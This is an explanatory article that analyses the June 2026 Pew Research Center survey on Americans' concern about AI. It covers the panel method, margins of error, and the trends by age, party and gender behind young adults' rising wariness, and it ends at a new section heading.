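# Young Americans' growing concern about AI: the Pew Research Center survey of June 2026

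## What did Pew ask in June 2026, and what did it find?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked US adults six times since November 2021 how they feel about the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into daily life. In the sixth round, in June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited. Among young adults (aged 18 to 29), the share was 55%. This was the first round in which a majority of that age group said so.

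Pew researchers Colleen McClain and Eugenie Park published these results on August 18, 2026, in a short article, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. It draws on two questions from a much longer survey, which 3,488 adults answered between June 22 and June 28. One is the question about concern and excitement. The other asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, and 71% said fewer.

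### The pollster and its panel

The Pew Research Center describes itself as nonprofit, nonpartisan and nonadvocacy. It does no work for hire, makes no policy recommendations and chooses its own subjects. It gets its money from its parent organization, The Pew Charitable Trusts, and from other donors. Pew says its donors have no influence on the research.

Pew conducts most of its American polling through the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Nobody can volunteer for it. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's master list of residential addresses and writes to them. It asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to complete a first survey, which ends with an invitation to join. Choosing by birthday keeps the selection random within each household. Otherwise,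 the answers would tend to come from whoever opens the mail or likes surveys. Until 2018, Pew recruited by calling random telephone numbers.

Pollsters call this kind of panel probability-based, because nearly every adult has some chance of being invited. The alternative is an opt-in panel, which anyone can join online and which can give very inaccurate results, especially for young people. Max Roser of the research site Our World in Data cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, it found 3%. For that reason, Roser (2026) leaves opt-in polls out of a comparison of AI surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

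Pew sends out one or two surveys a month, each usually to only part of its panel, and numbers them as waves; the June 2026 survey was Wave 195. Panel members answer many surveys, and being asked repeatedly about a subject may lead them to pay it more attention than they otherwise would, an effect pollsters call panel conditioning. Most studies, including one of Pew's own, suggest that it does little harm to the data.

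Pew also recruits new members every year, partly to replace people who have dropped out and partly to add new 18-year-olds. Many of the under-30s who answered in 2021 had turned 30 by 2026, and younger people had taken their place. An age group's opinion can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind, an effect known as cohort replacement.

Pew invited 4,069 panel members to take the Wave 195 survey, and 3,488 (86%) completed it. Most of the others never logged on or picked up the phone. According to the Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 3,362 people answered online and 126 spoke to an interviewer, in English or Spanish. The polling firm SSRS did the fieldwork and paid each respondent between $5 and $20.

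The 86% response rate makes participation look somewhat higher than it was, because it counts only people who were already on the panel. Pew also publishes a cumulative response rate, which goes back to the first letter or call and comes to 3%. It is the product of four rates: about 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active when Wave 195 began, and 86% of the members sampled replied.

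The few people who answer aren't typical of the public, so Pew weights the responses, counting some people more than others to make the sample match the population. Each person's starting weight reflects their chance of joining the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights to match outside figures on age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party, frequency of internet use and the 2024 vote, among other things. Weighting also corrects for Pew's decision to invite every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel, which it made to have enough of them to report on separately. They made up 540 of the 3,488 respondents, more than their share of the public, and weighting reduces their effect on the overall results to match that share.

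Weighting can only correct for traits on the list, though. If people who distrust new technology turn down online surveys more often than others of the same age, education and party, weighting would correct for that only to the extent that distrust correlates with a listed trait, such as how often they use the internet.

The margin of sampling error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance differences between a random sample and the whole population. At 95% confidence, the Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for all adults and 4.7 points for the 569 respondents under 30.

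### The concern question

In the questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the Pew Research Center asked respondents how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel overall. They could choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited", or "equally concerned and excited". The concerned share is the percentage who chose "more concerned than excited", so it excludes people who feel both equally.

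To limit the effect of answer order, Pew shows some people excitement first and others concern first, while "equally" always comes last. The question is also the first in the published questionnaire, so Pew had not just prompted people to think about job losses before they answered. Telephone interviewers accept "don't know" but don't offer it as an option. Pew groups those replies with refusals and blanks, and the combined group made up 1% of responses in June.

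Pew does not tell respondents what AI is, though the 2021 version opened with a sentence about computer programs that learn human tasks. One person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of driverless taxis or software that screens job applications, and the data can't distinguish between them.

### The answers

Among all adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited than concerned. The age groups differed less than one might expect from the headlines about the young:

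| Age | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Both equally, or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| 50–64 | 47% | 8% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 4% | 37% |

The first two columns come from McClain and Park, and the last is the remainder. Concern is highest in the youngest and oldest groups and lowest among people aged 50 to 64, the only group where it is below half. That group also has the largest share of people in the middle.

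Young adults were about as likely as people aged 65 and over to be mainly concerned about AI, but they were more likely to be mainly excited. Five young adults were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited, compared with a ratio of about fifteen to one in the older group.

Roser points out that when a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it, which leaves fewer to report a positive view. A Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, which offered no middle answer, found that 34% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm. The question differs from Pew's in other ways too, so the gap between 34% and Pew's 9% doesn't isolate the effect of the middle answer. But the share of Americans who see anything good in AI is larger than 9%, since the 37% who chose Pew's middle answer are, on the face of it, excited as well.

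### What the answer measures

The concern question measures only whether a person's concern about AI is stronger than, weaker than, or equal to their excitement, not how strong either feeling is.

A student who finds AI-written search results slightly off-putting and has no great hopes for the technology might score 2 out of 10 for concern and 1 for excitement. A translator convinced that AI will end her career and possibly the human race might score 10 and 1. Both would count equally as "more concerned than excited". A programmer who is both badly frightened and thrilled by AI, at 9 and 9, would fall in the middle category and not in the concerned share, although he worries far more than the student. Someone who feels nothing about AI, at 0 and 0, could only choose the same middle category or leave the question blank.

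The concerned share is therefore the percentage of people whose worry outweighs their excitement. It doesn't measure how much they worry, and it can rise without anyone becoming more afraid. If the programmer's excitement fell from 9 to 5 and his fear stayed the same, he would join the concerned group.

Other pollsters do ask how strongly people feel about AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser reports both results. They suggest that a good deal of American concern is more than mild unease, which Pew's 52% could not show.

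Pew's two June 2026 questions also didn't cover why people feel as they do. The headline of the August release puts young adults' wariness next to their expectation of job losses, and the two may well be connected, since job loss was already among the top reasons that concerned Americans gave Pew in 2021. But someone who expects fewer jobs may worry mainly about something else, or may not mind the losses.

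The answer also doesn't show what policy a person supports, since two people can be equally concerned and want quite different things from the government. In June 2025 the concerned share was 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats, yet the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* describes a wide gap between the parties in how much they trust the United States to regulate AI.

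The answer also doesn't mean that respondents oppose AI in general. The same Wave 195 respondents answered questions about medicine, and Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found them generally willing to let AI handle administrative and medical tasks with human oversight. They were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable. People evidently favor some uses of AI over others, and a single question about "daily life" averages over those differences.

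### What was new

The June 2026 survey was the first to find a majority among young adults, up from 47% a year earlier. The figure for people aged 30 to 49 also passed half for the first time, though at 51% it did so by a single point, well within the margin of error. McClain and Park do not remark on this second result.

The national figure was also 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to the topline (the published table of results for the whole sample) of the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Any turn against AI among Americans as a whole had therefore happened by 2023, about three years before the August release.

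In June 2026, adults under 30 had the second-highest concerned share of the four age groups, after having the lowest in each of the five earlier rounds. Adults 65 and over had the highest, at 59%. That is four points above adults under 30, a gap too small to mean much in a sample of this size, and McClain and Park treat young adults as level with both the oldest group and people in their 30s and 40s.

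## How precise is the figure for adults under 30?

Whether a four-point gap is meaningful depends largely on how many people answered, and only 569 people under 30 did so in June 2026. The margin of error for that group is 4.7 points, which is small enough to show that far more young adults are mainly concerned about AI than in 2022, but barely small enough to show that a majority are.

### Why the margin is 4.7 points

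*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) covers other questions from the same survey and lists the number of respondents and the margin of error for each age group. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those figures.

| Age | Respondents | Pew's margin | Margin if this were a simple random sample | Simple random sample with Pew's margin |
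| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 569 | ±4.7 | ±4.1 | about 435 people |
| 30–49 | 1,256 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | about 1,000 people |
| 50–64 | 902 | ±3.5 | ±3.3 | about 780 people |
| 65 and over | 756 | ±3.9 | ±3.6 | about 630 people |

In a simple random sample, everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, and everyone selected answers. For a result near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people in the sample. With 569 people, that is 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

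The other 0.6 of a point comes from weighting. When some people count for more than others, the result depends heavily on fewer of them. Suppose 500 people answer a survey, and half of them count three times as much as the rest. Those 250 people supply three quarters of the result, and if they are unusual, the others can't do much to offset them. To measure the lost precision, statisticians square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. Here the answer is 400, so the 500 people are only as informative as 400 who count equally. By the same reasoning, Pew's 569 young adults are as informative as about 435 who count equally.

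To limit the loss of precision, Pew trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that no respondent counts for an extreme amount. The weighted sample then matches the population slightly less well, but the margin of error is smaller.

Weighting used to reduce precision much more. The Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reports a margin of 4.3 points for the 930 people under 30 who answered in December 2022, about what 520 equally weighted people would give. The loss was probably greater because Pew then invited every active member of its panel and relied on weighting to correct any differences between the panel's young members and young Americans in general. It now invites different kinds of members at different rates, which brings the respondents closer to the population before any weighting. So although the number of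 young respondents has fallen by almost 40% since 2022, the margin has grown by only 0.4 points.

### A narrow majority

A result of 55% with a margin of error of 4.7 points gives a range from 50.3% to 59.7%. The low end is 0.3 points above 50%, so by the usual standard the survey shows a majority.

Even that small gap above 50% depends on rounding. Pew publishes whole percentages, so 55% could stand for anything from 54.5% to just under 55.5%. At 54.5%, the range would begin at 49.8%. About one in twenty ranges calculated to the 95% standard also misses the true value. It is still most likely that more than half of young adults are mainly concerned, but a repeat of the survey the following week could easily have produced 49% or 51%.

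### Comparing the age groups

The difference between two groups is less certain than either group's figure, because both figures could be off. Its margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For adults under 30 and people aged 50 to 64, that is √(4.7² + 3.5²), or about 5.9 points. This is smaller than the two margins added together because chance errors in separate groups are unrelated and often partly cancel out.

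The concerned share is 8 points higher among young adults than among people aged 50 to 64. That gap is larger than its margin of error of 5.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share among young adults is also 4 points higher than among people aged 30 to 49 and 4 points lower than among people aged 65 and over. Those gaps are within their margins of 5.6 and 6.1 points, so they could be due to chance.

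McClain and Park call the young "on par" with both groups, but this means only that the measured differences are within the margin of error. A real gap of several points could exist. Pew would have needed about twice as many respondents in each group to establish a 4-point gap between young adults and people aged 30 to 49. The young group's second place among the four is therefore uncertain, as is the order of the two middle groups, which are 4 points apart with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

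The difference in excitement is more certain. Pew's margin of 4.7 points applies to results near 50%, and margins shrink as a percentage moves away from there. The margin is about 2.9 points for the 11% of young adults who are mainly excited and about 1.5 points for the 4% of people aged 65 and over. The gap of 7 points is about twice the combined margin of 3.3, so young adults do seem more likely than the oldest group to be mainly excited. The ratio of five concerned young adults to every excited one is much less precise, and could plausibly be four to one or almost seven to one.

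### The rise from 47% to 55%

In June 2025, 761 people under 30 answered the concern question, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Combining that with the 2026 margin of 4.7 points gives a margin of √(4.7² + 4.2²), or 6.3 points, for the change between the two surveys. The concerned share rose by 8 points, which is more than that margin, but the size of the increase is much less certain and could be from about 2 to about 14 points.

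The ranges for the two years, 42.8% to 51.2% in 2025 and 50.3% to 59.7% in 2026, overlap slightly, but this overlap is a misleading test of whether opinion changed. For the true shares to be equal, the 2025 figure would have to be a good deal too low and the 2026 figure a good deal too high, which is less likely than either error alone. Rounding doesn't affect this conclusion, because the unrounded rise must have been at least 7 points.

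A better reason for caution is that Pew reports four age groups. If opinion had not changed, a given group would still show a change of 8 points or more, up or down, in about one in 80 comparisons at these sample sizes. The chance that at least one of four such groups would do so is about one in 20. Readers who pick out the most striking change in the table will therefore find a false one more often than the margin of error suggests. The same table shows a 5-point fall since 2025 among people aged 50 to 64, which just exceeds its margin of 4.7, but few people would draw a conclusion from it.

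The increase among young adults is more credible because it continued an earlier one, and chance is unlikely to explain two such increases in a row. In August 2024, 763 people under 30 answered the survey, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The share of them who were concerned rose by 8 points from then to June 2025, with a margin of error of 5.9 points for the change. From August 2024 to June 2026, the share rose by 16 points, with a margin of 6.2.

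These calculations treat each survey as an independent sample, but Pew draws from the same panel each time, so some people will have answered more than once. Because people's views tend to carry over from one year to the next, this overlap should make the estimates of change somewhat more precise than the margins imply.

It is harder to show that young adults changed more than everyone else. Between 2025 and 2026, the concerned share rose by 8 points among young adults and by 3 among people aged 30 to 49. The difference between those changes is 5 points, but its margin of error is about 7.5 points because it combines four estimates. The one-year data therefore can't establish that concern rose faster among young adults than among people in their 30s and 40s. The two-year comparison provides stronger evidence of a difference. Since August 2024, the concerned share has risen 12 points more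 among young adults than among people aged 30 to 49, with a margin of error of 7.4 points.

### What a 3% response rate means

All of these margins cover only the error from random sampling. Almost nobody Pew approached answered, and the margins don't account for any differences between the people who did and those who didn't.

Suppose Pew approaches 1,000 people and invites everyone who answers its first survey to join the panel. At the rates reported for June 2026, about 120 people answer, and 89 of them join. By the time of the June survey, 36 are still active, and 31 complete it. Most of the loss comes at the start, when 880 people ignore or decline the first approach.

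Some people ask to leave the panel. About once a year, Pew also removes members who have missed several surveys in a row or have not completed an annual survey about themselves, according to the Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023). In summer 2023, 1,494 of the 5,338 people who joined when the panel began in 2014 were still active, as were 4,097 of the 8,778 who joined in 2018.

The bias this can cause equals the share of people who are missing multiplied by the difference between them and those who answered. When 97% of people are missing, the bias is almost as large as the difference. Suppose that, after weighting, the young adults who answered were 5 points more likely to be mainly concerned than those who didn't. The true share would then be about 50%, not a clear majority, instead of 55%. The survey alone can't rule this out because it has no answers from the people who are missing.

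A low response rate doesn't prove that the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Survey researchers have generally found that the rate alone is a weak guide to the size of the bias. A poll can be accurate on one subject and well off on another, depending on whether respondents are unusual in a way that affects their answers. Random recruitment also helps, because people can't volunteer for the panel in order to complain about AI.

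Weighting corrects for differences that come from traits on Pew's list. If graduates answer more often than other people and also think differently about AI, Pew can give each graduate's answers less weight. The list includes volunteer work, probably because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys. Interest in technology news isn't on the list, and it could push the figure either way, depending on whether people who follow that news have become more worried about AI or more enthusiastic.

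The change between years is more reliable than the figure for any one year, because a bias that stays constant raises or lowers every figure by the same amount and disappears when one is subtracted from another. The cumulative response rate was 3% in November 2021, according to the Pew Research Center (2022), then 4% in December 2022 and 3% in each round since, which makes a constant bias plausible, though not certain. Among people who had joined the panel, the share still active fell from 49% in 2022 to 34% in 2025, then rose to 40% in 2026, so the kind of person who remains may have changed a little.

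### Could repeated surveys have made people more worried?

Some panel members have now answered the concern question several times. If panel conditioning tended to move people from the middle category to concern, the concerned share would rise among panel members even if it did not rise among the public.

Repeated questioning is a poor explanation for the rise in concern among young adults. Pew admits only adults to its panel, and people aged 18 to 29 in June 2026 were between 13 and 25 when it first asked the question in November 2021, so many of them were too young to take part in the early rounds. If repeated questioning were raising concern, the increase should have been greatest among the longest-standing members, but it was greatest among adults under 30, who have had the least time to belong. Older members have had more chances to answer repeatedly, yet the concerned share among people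 aged 50 and over has not risen since 2023.

### The change of wording after 2021

In 2021, Pew introduced the concern question by describing AI programs as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognizing speech or pictures". It then asked about the increased use of "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life. Pew has used the current, shorter wording since December 2022.

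The Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) places the description one question earlier, before a question about how much people had heard or read about AI. It was in the same place in December 2022. Respondents in those two rounds therefore read it shortly before answering the concern question, whereas the 2026 respondents had no description.

Recognizing speech or pictures sounds harmless, so people who have just read that description may worry less than people left to rely on their own idea of AI. If so, dropping the description would have raised the concerned share even with no real change in opinion.

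Two comparisons suggest that the description's effect was small at most. The concerned share among young adults rose by 13 points between December 2022 and summer 2023, though both surveys used the same description and surrounding questions. The margin of error for that change was probably about 6 points, since the two surveys were almost equal in size and Pew ran them in the same way. Pew removed the description between 2023 and 2026, and the concerned share among all adults stayed between 50% and 52%. If the description had made people much less concerned, removing it should have raised the national figure noticeably, unless a real decline in concern offset the increase.

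The 2021 figure adds little to the trend. The share of young adults who were concerned was 31% in 2021 and 29% in December 2022, a difference smaller than the margin of error on the 2022 figure alone. The share then rose 26 points to 55%, slightly more than the increase measured from 2021. The margin of error on the 26-point increase is 6.4 points.

| Starting point | Young adults who answered | Margin for that figure | Rise to June 2026 | Margin for the rise |
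| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 930 | ±4.3 | 26 points | ±6.4 |
| August 2024 | 763 | ±4.1 | 16 points | ±6.2 |
| June 2025 | 761 | ±4.2 | 8 points | ±6.3 |

### The move to telephone interviews

From October 2016 to June 2024, Pew conducted every survey of the panel online (Pew Research Center, 2026) and gave tablets and data plans to members without internet at home. Since then, it has also interviewed some people by telephone. In the concern series, phone interviews began with the August 2024 round, when 215 of 5,410 respondents answered that way, followed by 181 of 5,023 in 2025 and 126 of 3,488 in 2026.

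People sometimes answer questions differently over the phone than online. They may soften an opinion when speaking to an interviewer, or remember the last option they heard better than the first. Telephone interviews make up less than 4% of the 2026 sample. If they were equally common at all ages, about 20 of the 569 young respondents were interviewed by phone. The real number may well be lower because young people are the least likely to lack internet access. Even if those 20 differed from the rest by 30 points, they would change the young adults' figure by only about 1 point.

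Pew also changed fieldwork companies at the same time, from Ipsos for the first three rounds to SSRS for the last three, and began inviting a sample of the panel to each of these surveys instead of the whole panel. Together, these changes don't seem to have inflated the figure for young adults. That would have made it jump in August 2024, but it fell from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The 16-point rise came afterwards, in three rounds with the same fieldwork company and nearly the same proportion of telephone interviews.

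Between August 2024 and June 2025, Pew began weighting its sample to match outside figures for the balance of parties within each age group and for the 2024 vote. It had already weighted by party, but not within age groups. The change could have moved the young adults' figure if young Republicans and young Democrats felt very differently about AI. The effect was probably slight, because the two parties were only a point apart among all adults in June 2025. Pew used the same weighting variables in 2025 and 2026, so the change did not affect the latest 8-point rise either.

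## How did views change by age between 2021 and 2026?

Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the concerned share rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Since then, the national figure has barely changed, but young adults have become more concerned and people aged 50 to 64 less so.

The table shows the results McClain and Park published for each survey. In each cell, the first number is the percentage who were more concerned than excited, and the second is the percentage who were more excited than concerned.

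| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 / 25 | 34 / 21 | 41 / 13 | 43 / 11 | 37 / 18 |
| December 2022 | 29 / 19 | 34 / 18 | 43 / 14 | 45 / 10 | 38 / 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 / 17 | 48 / 13 | 59 / 7 | 61 / 4 | 52 / 10 |
| August 2024 | 39 / 19 | 47 / 14 | 56 / 7 | 59 / 4 | 51 / 11 |
| June 2025 | 47 / 14 | 48 / 15 | 52 / 7 | 56 / 4 | 50 / 10 |
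| June 2026 | 55 / 11 | 51 / 12 | 47 / 8 | 59 / 4 | 52 / 9 |

In 2021, 31% of young adults were mainly concerned about AI and 25% were mainly excited, the highest excited share of any age group. That share has since fallen more than in any other age group.

### The jump after ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Pew's second survey began less than two weeks later. The answers were almost the same as a year earlier, so that survey can still be used as a measure of views before ChatGPT affected them. By the first week of August 2023, the concerned share among all adults had risen from 38% to 52%.

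Most of the new concern came from the share of adults who felt equally concerned and excited, which fell by 10 points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Among young adults, the mainly excited share hardly changed in those months (from 19% to 17%), but the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from about 52% to 41%.

Many people must have changed their minds, because the panel changed very little. The panel's largest group of recruits, who joined in 2018, had 4,119 active members in December 2022 and 4,097 in summer 2023. Pew invited every active member both times.

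Greater awareness of AI doesn't explain the rise in concern by itself. According to the Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share who were concerned rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. The group that had heard a lot also grew, from 26% to 33% of adults. Because this group was less concerned than those who had heard a little, that growth alone would have slightly lowered the national figure.

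People may also have begun to picture something different when they heard "AI". One commentator told TechNewsWorld that consumers answering in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". Pew did not ask people what they had in mind until February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Without an earlier figure, the change since 2021 can't be measured.

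In the same months, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and researchers and executives warned about the dangers of AI in two widely reported open letters. Pew's surveys can't separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

### A flat average since 2023

The national figure is an average of the age groups, weighted by size, so a rise in one group can cancel out a fall in another. This table shows roughly how that happened, using rounded population shares.

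| Age | Share of US adults | Change in concerned share, 2023–2026 | Effect on the national figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | about 20% | +13 points | +2.6 |
| 30–49 | about 34% | +3 points | +1.0 |
| 50–64 | about 23% | −12 points | −2.8 |
| 65 and over | about 23% | −2 points | −0.5 |

The four effects add up to 0.3 percentage points, too little to show in whole percentages. Someone who saw only the national figure would conclude that opinion had settled in 2023.

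The trends went in opposite directions, but the gap between the most and least concerned age groups narrowed from 19 points in 2023 to 12 in 2026. In each of the first five surveys, concern rose with each older age group, but in 2026 it fell with age up to 64.

Young adults were 17 points less concerned about AI than people aged 50 to 64 in 2023, but 8 points more concerned in 2026. That is a swing of 25 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

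Half of young adults' 16-point rise in concern since August 2024 corresponds to a fall in excitement, which had held up during the earlier jump in 2023. The other half corresponds to a smaller middle category.

### Why did people aged 50 to 64 become less concerned?

The concerned share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 56%, then 52%, then 47% in 2026. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for this age group in 2021, and the 2023 survey was slightly larger. On that basis, the 12-point fall has a margin of about 4.5 points. Without the 2026 survey, the fall would be 7 points, with a margin of about 4. The 2026 share is 4 points above the December 2022 level, a difference that could be due to chance.

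These people became more ambivalent about AI. The share who were neither mainly excited nor mainly concerned, nearly all of whom felt both equally, grew from 34% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. The share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 7% to 8%.

A separate Pew survey in February 2026 also found people aged 50 to 64 less negative about AI than young adults. Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of the older group expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 48% of young adults. When asked about the effect on them personally, 28% of the older group and 37% of young adults expected it to be negative.

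McClain and Park do not comment on the decline. Pew has not asked people why they became less concerned, but its published figures allow rough tests of some possible reasons.

Changes in the group's membership may account for some of the 12-point fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. People who were 50 to 64 in the summer of 2023 were about 53 to 67 by June 2026. Roughly four fifths were still in that age group, where the concerned share was 47%, and the rest had joined the oldest group, where it was 59%. If opinion is uniform within each group, about 49% of these people were concerned in 2026, down 10 points from 2023. So the change in membership explains only about 2 of the 12 points.

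Familiarity with AI may have slightly reduced concern among people aged 50 to 64. In June 2025, 62% of adults who interacted with AI less than several times a week were mainly concerned, compared with 42% to 45% of more frequent users. The share of infrequent users among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 46% in December 2022 to 39% in June 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. If that 7% of the group adopted the views of more frequent users, the group's concerned share would fall by only about 1 point. Infrequent use also became rarer among young adults over the same period, but their concern rose.

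Party politics could account for a similar amount. Between 2023 and June 2025, the concerned share fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. If people aged 50 to 64 were evenly split between the parties and moved like other members of their party, their concerned share would have fallen by 2 points, but it fell by 7. Republicans of that age may have moved further than other Republicans, but Pew's reports don't show them separately.

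People aged 50 to 64 have not become more hopeful about employment either. In 2026, slightly more of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than in 2024. Being close to retirement doesn't seem a good explanation either, because most people aged 65 and over have already retired, and their concern was almost as high in 2026 as in 2023. Most of the decline in concern among people aged 50 to 64 remains unexplained.

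### Did young adults change their minds?

Part of the rise could come from cohort replacement, if people who turned 18 after 2021 were more worried about AI than those who turned 30.

The first survey, in November 2021, and the latest were about four years and eight months apart. The 18-to-29 group covers 12 years of age, so if people are spread evenly across those ages, about 39% of the 2026 group was under 18 at the time of the first survey.

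If none of those adults changed their minds and 31% of them were still mainly concerned in 2026, they would contribute 19 points to the group's total (0.614 × 31). For the total to reach 55%, the newcomers would have to contribute the other 36 points, so 93% of them would have to be mainly concerned (36 ÷ 0.386). No age group in any of the six surveys has exceeded 61%.

The same calculation can start from any of the surveys. The last column below shows the highest share of young adults who could have been mainly concerned by June 2026 if nobody had changed their mind and every newcomer had been mainly concerned. The measured share was 55%.

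| Starting survey | Concerned share then | Newcomers by June 2026 | Highest possible share in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31% | 39% | 58% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 24% | 56% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 16% | 48% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 9% | 52% |

Even if all the newcomers held this view, the share would not reach 55% from three of the five starting points. Sampling error could account for some of these gaps, but nearly all the newcomers would still have to hold the view.

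The assumption of equal numbers at each age is roughly correct, because the United States had about 4 million births a year when these people were born. It is less certain that the 18-to-25-year-olds of 2021, who were still in the group in 2026, started at the same level of concern as the whole group. They may have been more concerned than people in their late twenties. If 40% of them were mainly concerned, only about 17% of the people aged 26 to 29 could have been, and the newcomers would still need to reach 79%. Sampling error also affects this estimate. If the true figure in 2026 was 50%, the newcomers would need to reach 80%.

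Many people probably changed their minds, but newcomers replacing people who aged out of the group may also have contributed to the rise. For example, if 70% of the newcomers were mainly concerned, about 46% of the rest of the group would have to be as well, up from 31% in 2021.

The conclusion is similar for the people who were young adults in 2021. By June 2026, they were about 22 to 34, so some were in the youngest age group, where 55% were mainly concerned, and the rest were in the next group, where 51% were. If opinion is uniform within each group, about 53% of these people were mainly concerned, 22 points more than in 2021.

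Pew could test this more directly, because it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. Of the panel members who had joined by spring 2021, 10,767 were active in November 2021 and 9,956 were active in December 2022, according to recruitment tables from Pew and its report on the later survey. By matching each person's answers over time, Pew could count how many people moved from excitement or the middle category to concern, and how many moved the other way. The published percentages show only the net result. Matching would also separate newcomers from people who had answered before.

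Such a comparison would be less precise for the recent rise, because Pew now invites only part of its panel. Probably no more than half of the young adults who answered in 2026 had also answered in June 2025. The people who stay on the panel may also differ from those who leave. But answers from even a few hundred people who took both surveys would be better evidence that people changed their minds than any calculation from group averages.

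### Republicans and Democrats trade places

In November 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were mainly concerned, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). The margin of error was a little over 2 points for each group, so the 14-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Concern jumped in both parties in 2023, reaching 59% among Republicans and 46% among Democrats. It then fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, and by June 2025 the two were level, at 50% and 51%, the Pew Research Center reported. Over the whole period, concern rose by 20 points among Democrats and by 5 among Republicans. The national figure stayed flat after 2023 even though the parties moved in opposite directions, as age groups also did.

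The change of president in January 2025 may have contributed. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose 20 points, to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Gottfried and colleagues, who report these figures, do not link them to the concern question, but the figures show that some opinions about AI have shifted along party lines in the same directions as concern.

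Growing concern among Democrats doesn't explain the rise among young adults well, even though young adults lean Democratic. Between 2023 and June 2025, the concerned share rose by 5 points among both young adults and Democrats, so party trends could account for the whole rise only if every young adult were a Democrat. If 60% were Democrats and 40% Republicans, and each group moved like the rest of its party, concern among young adults would have fallen by about half a point.

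A shift in young adults' party support wouldn't explain it either, because Democrats and Republicans were almost equally concerned about AI by June 2025. This reasoning would fail if young Democrats and young Republicans differed much more from each other than older ones do, or if young Democrats had changed their views much more than other Democrats.

Pew's published results don't show whether either party contributed more to the latest 8-point rise in concern among young adults. The June 2025 report gives figures by age and by party, but not for young Democrats and young Republicans separately. The August 2026 release breaks the concern question down only by age.

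### Men and women

Women are more wary of AI than men are. A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found that 55% of women and 45% of men were mainly concerned about AI, while 8% of women and 13% of men were mainly excited. The 10-point gap in concern has a margin of error of about 3 points. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too fast.

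A change in the proportion of women among young respondents can't explain the rise, because Pew weights each age group to match the population's balance of men and women. Concern probably rose among both young men and young women, though perhaps faster among young women. If young men's views had not changed since August 2024, the share of young women who were concerned would have had to rise by about 32 points to lift the average by 16. If both had started at 39%, young women would now be at 71%, 32 points above young men. That gap would be more than three times as wide as the one between women and men among all adults in 2025.

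Pew has the data to compare young men with young women, but its August release doesn't report the two groups separately. The June 2026 sample included about 280 of each, so each group's figures would have a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and only a gap of about 10 points or more would be statistically significant.

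## Do other American polls show the same turn among the young?

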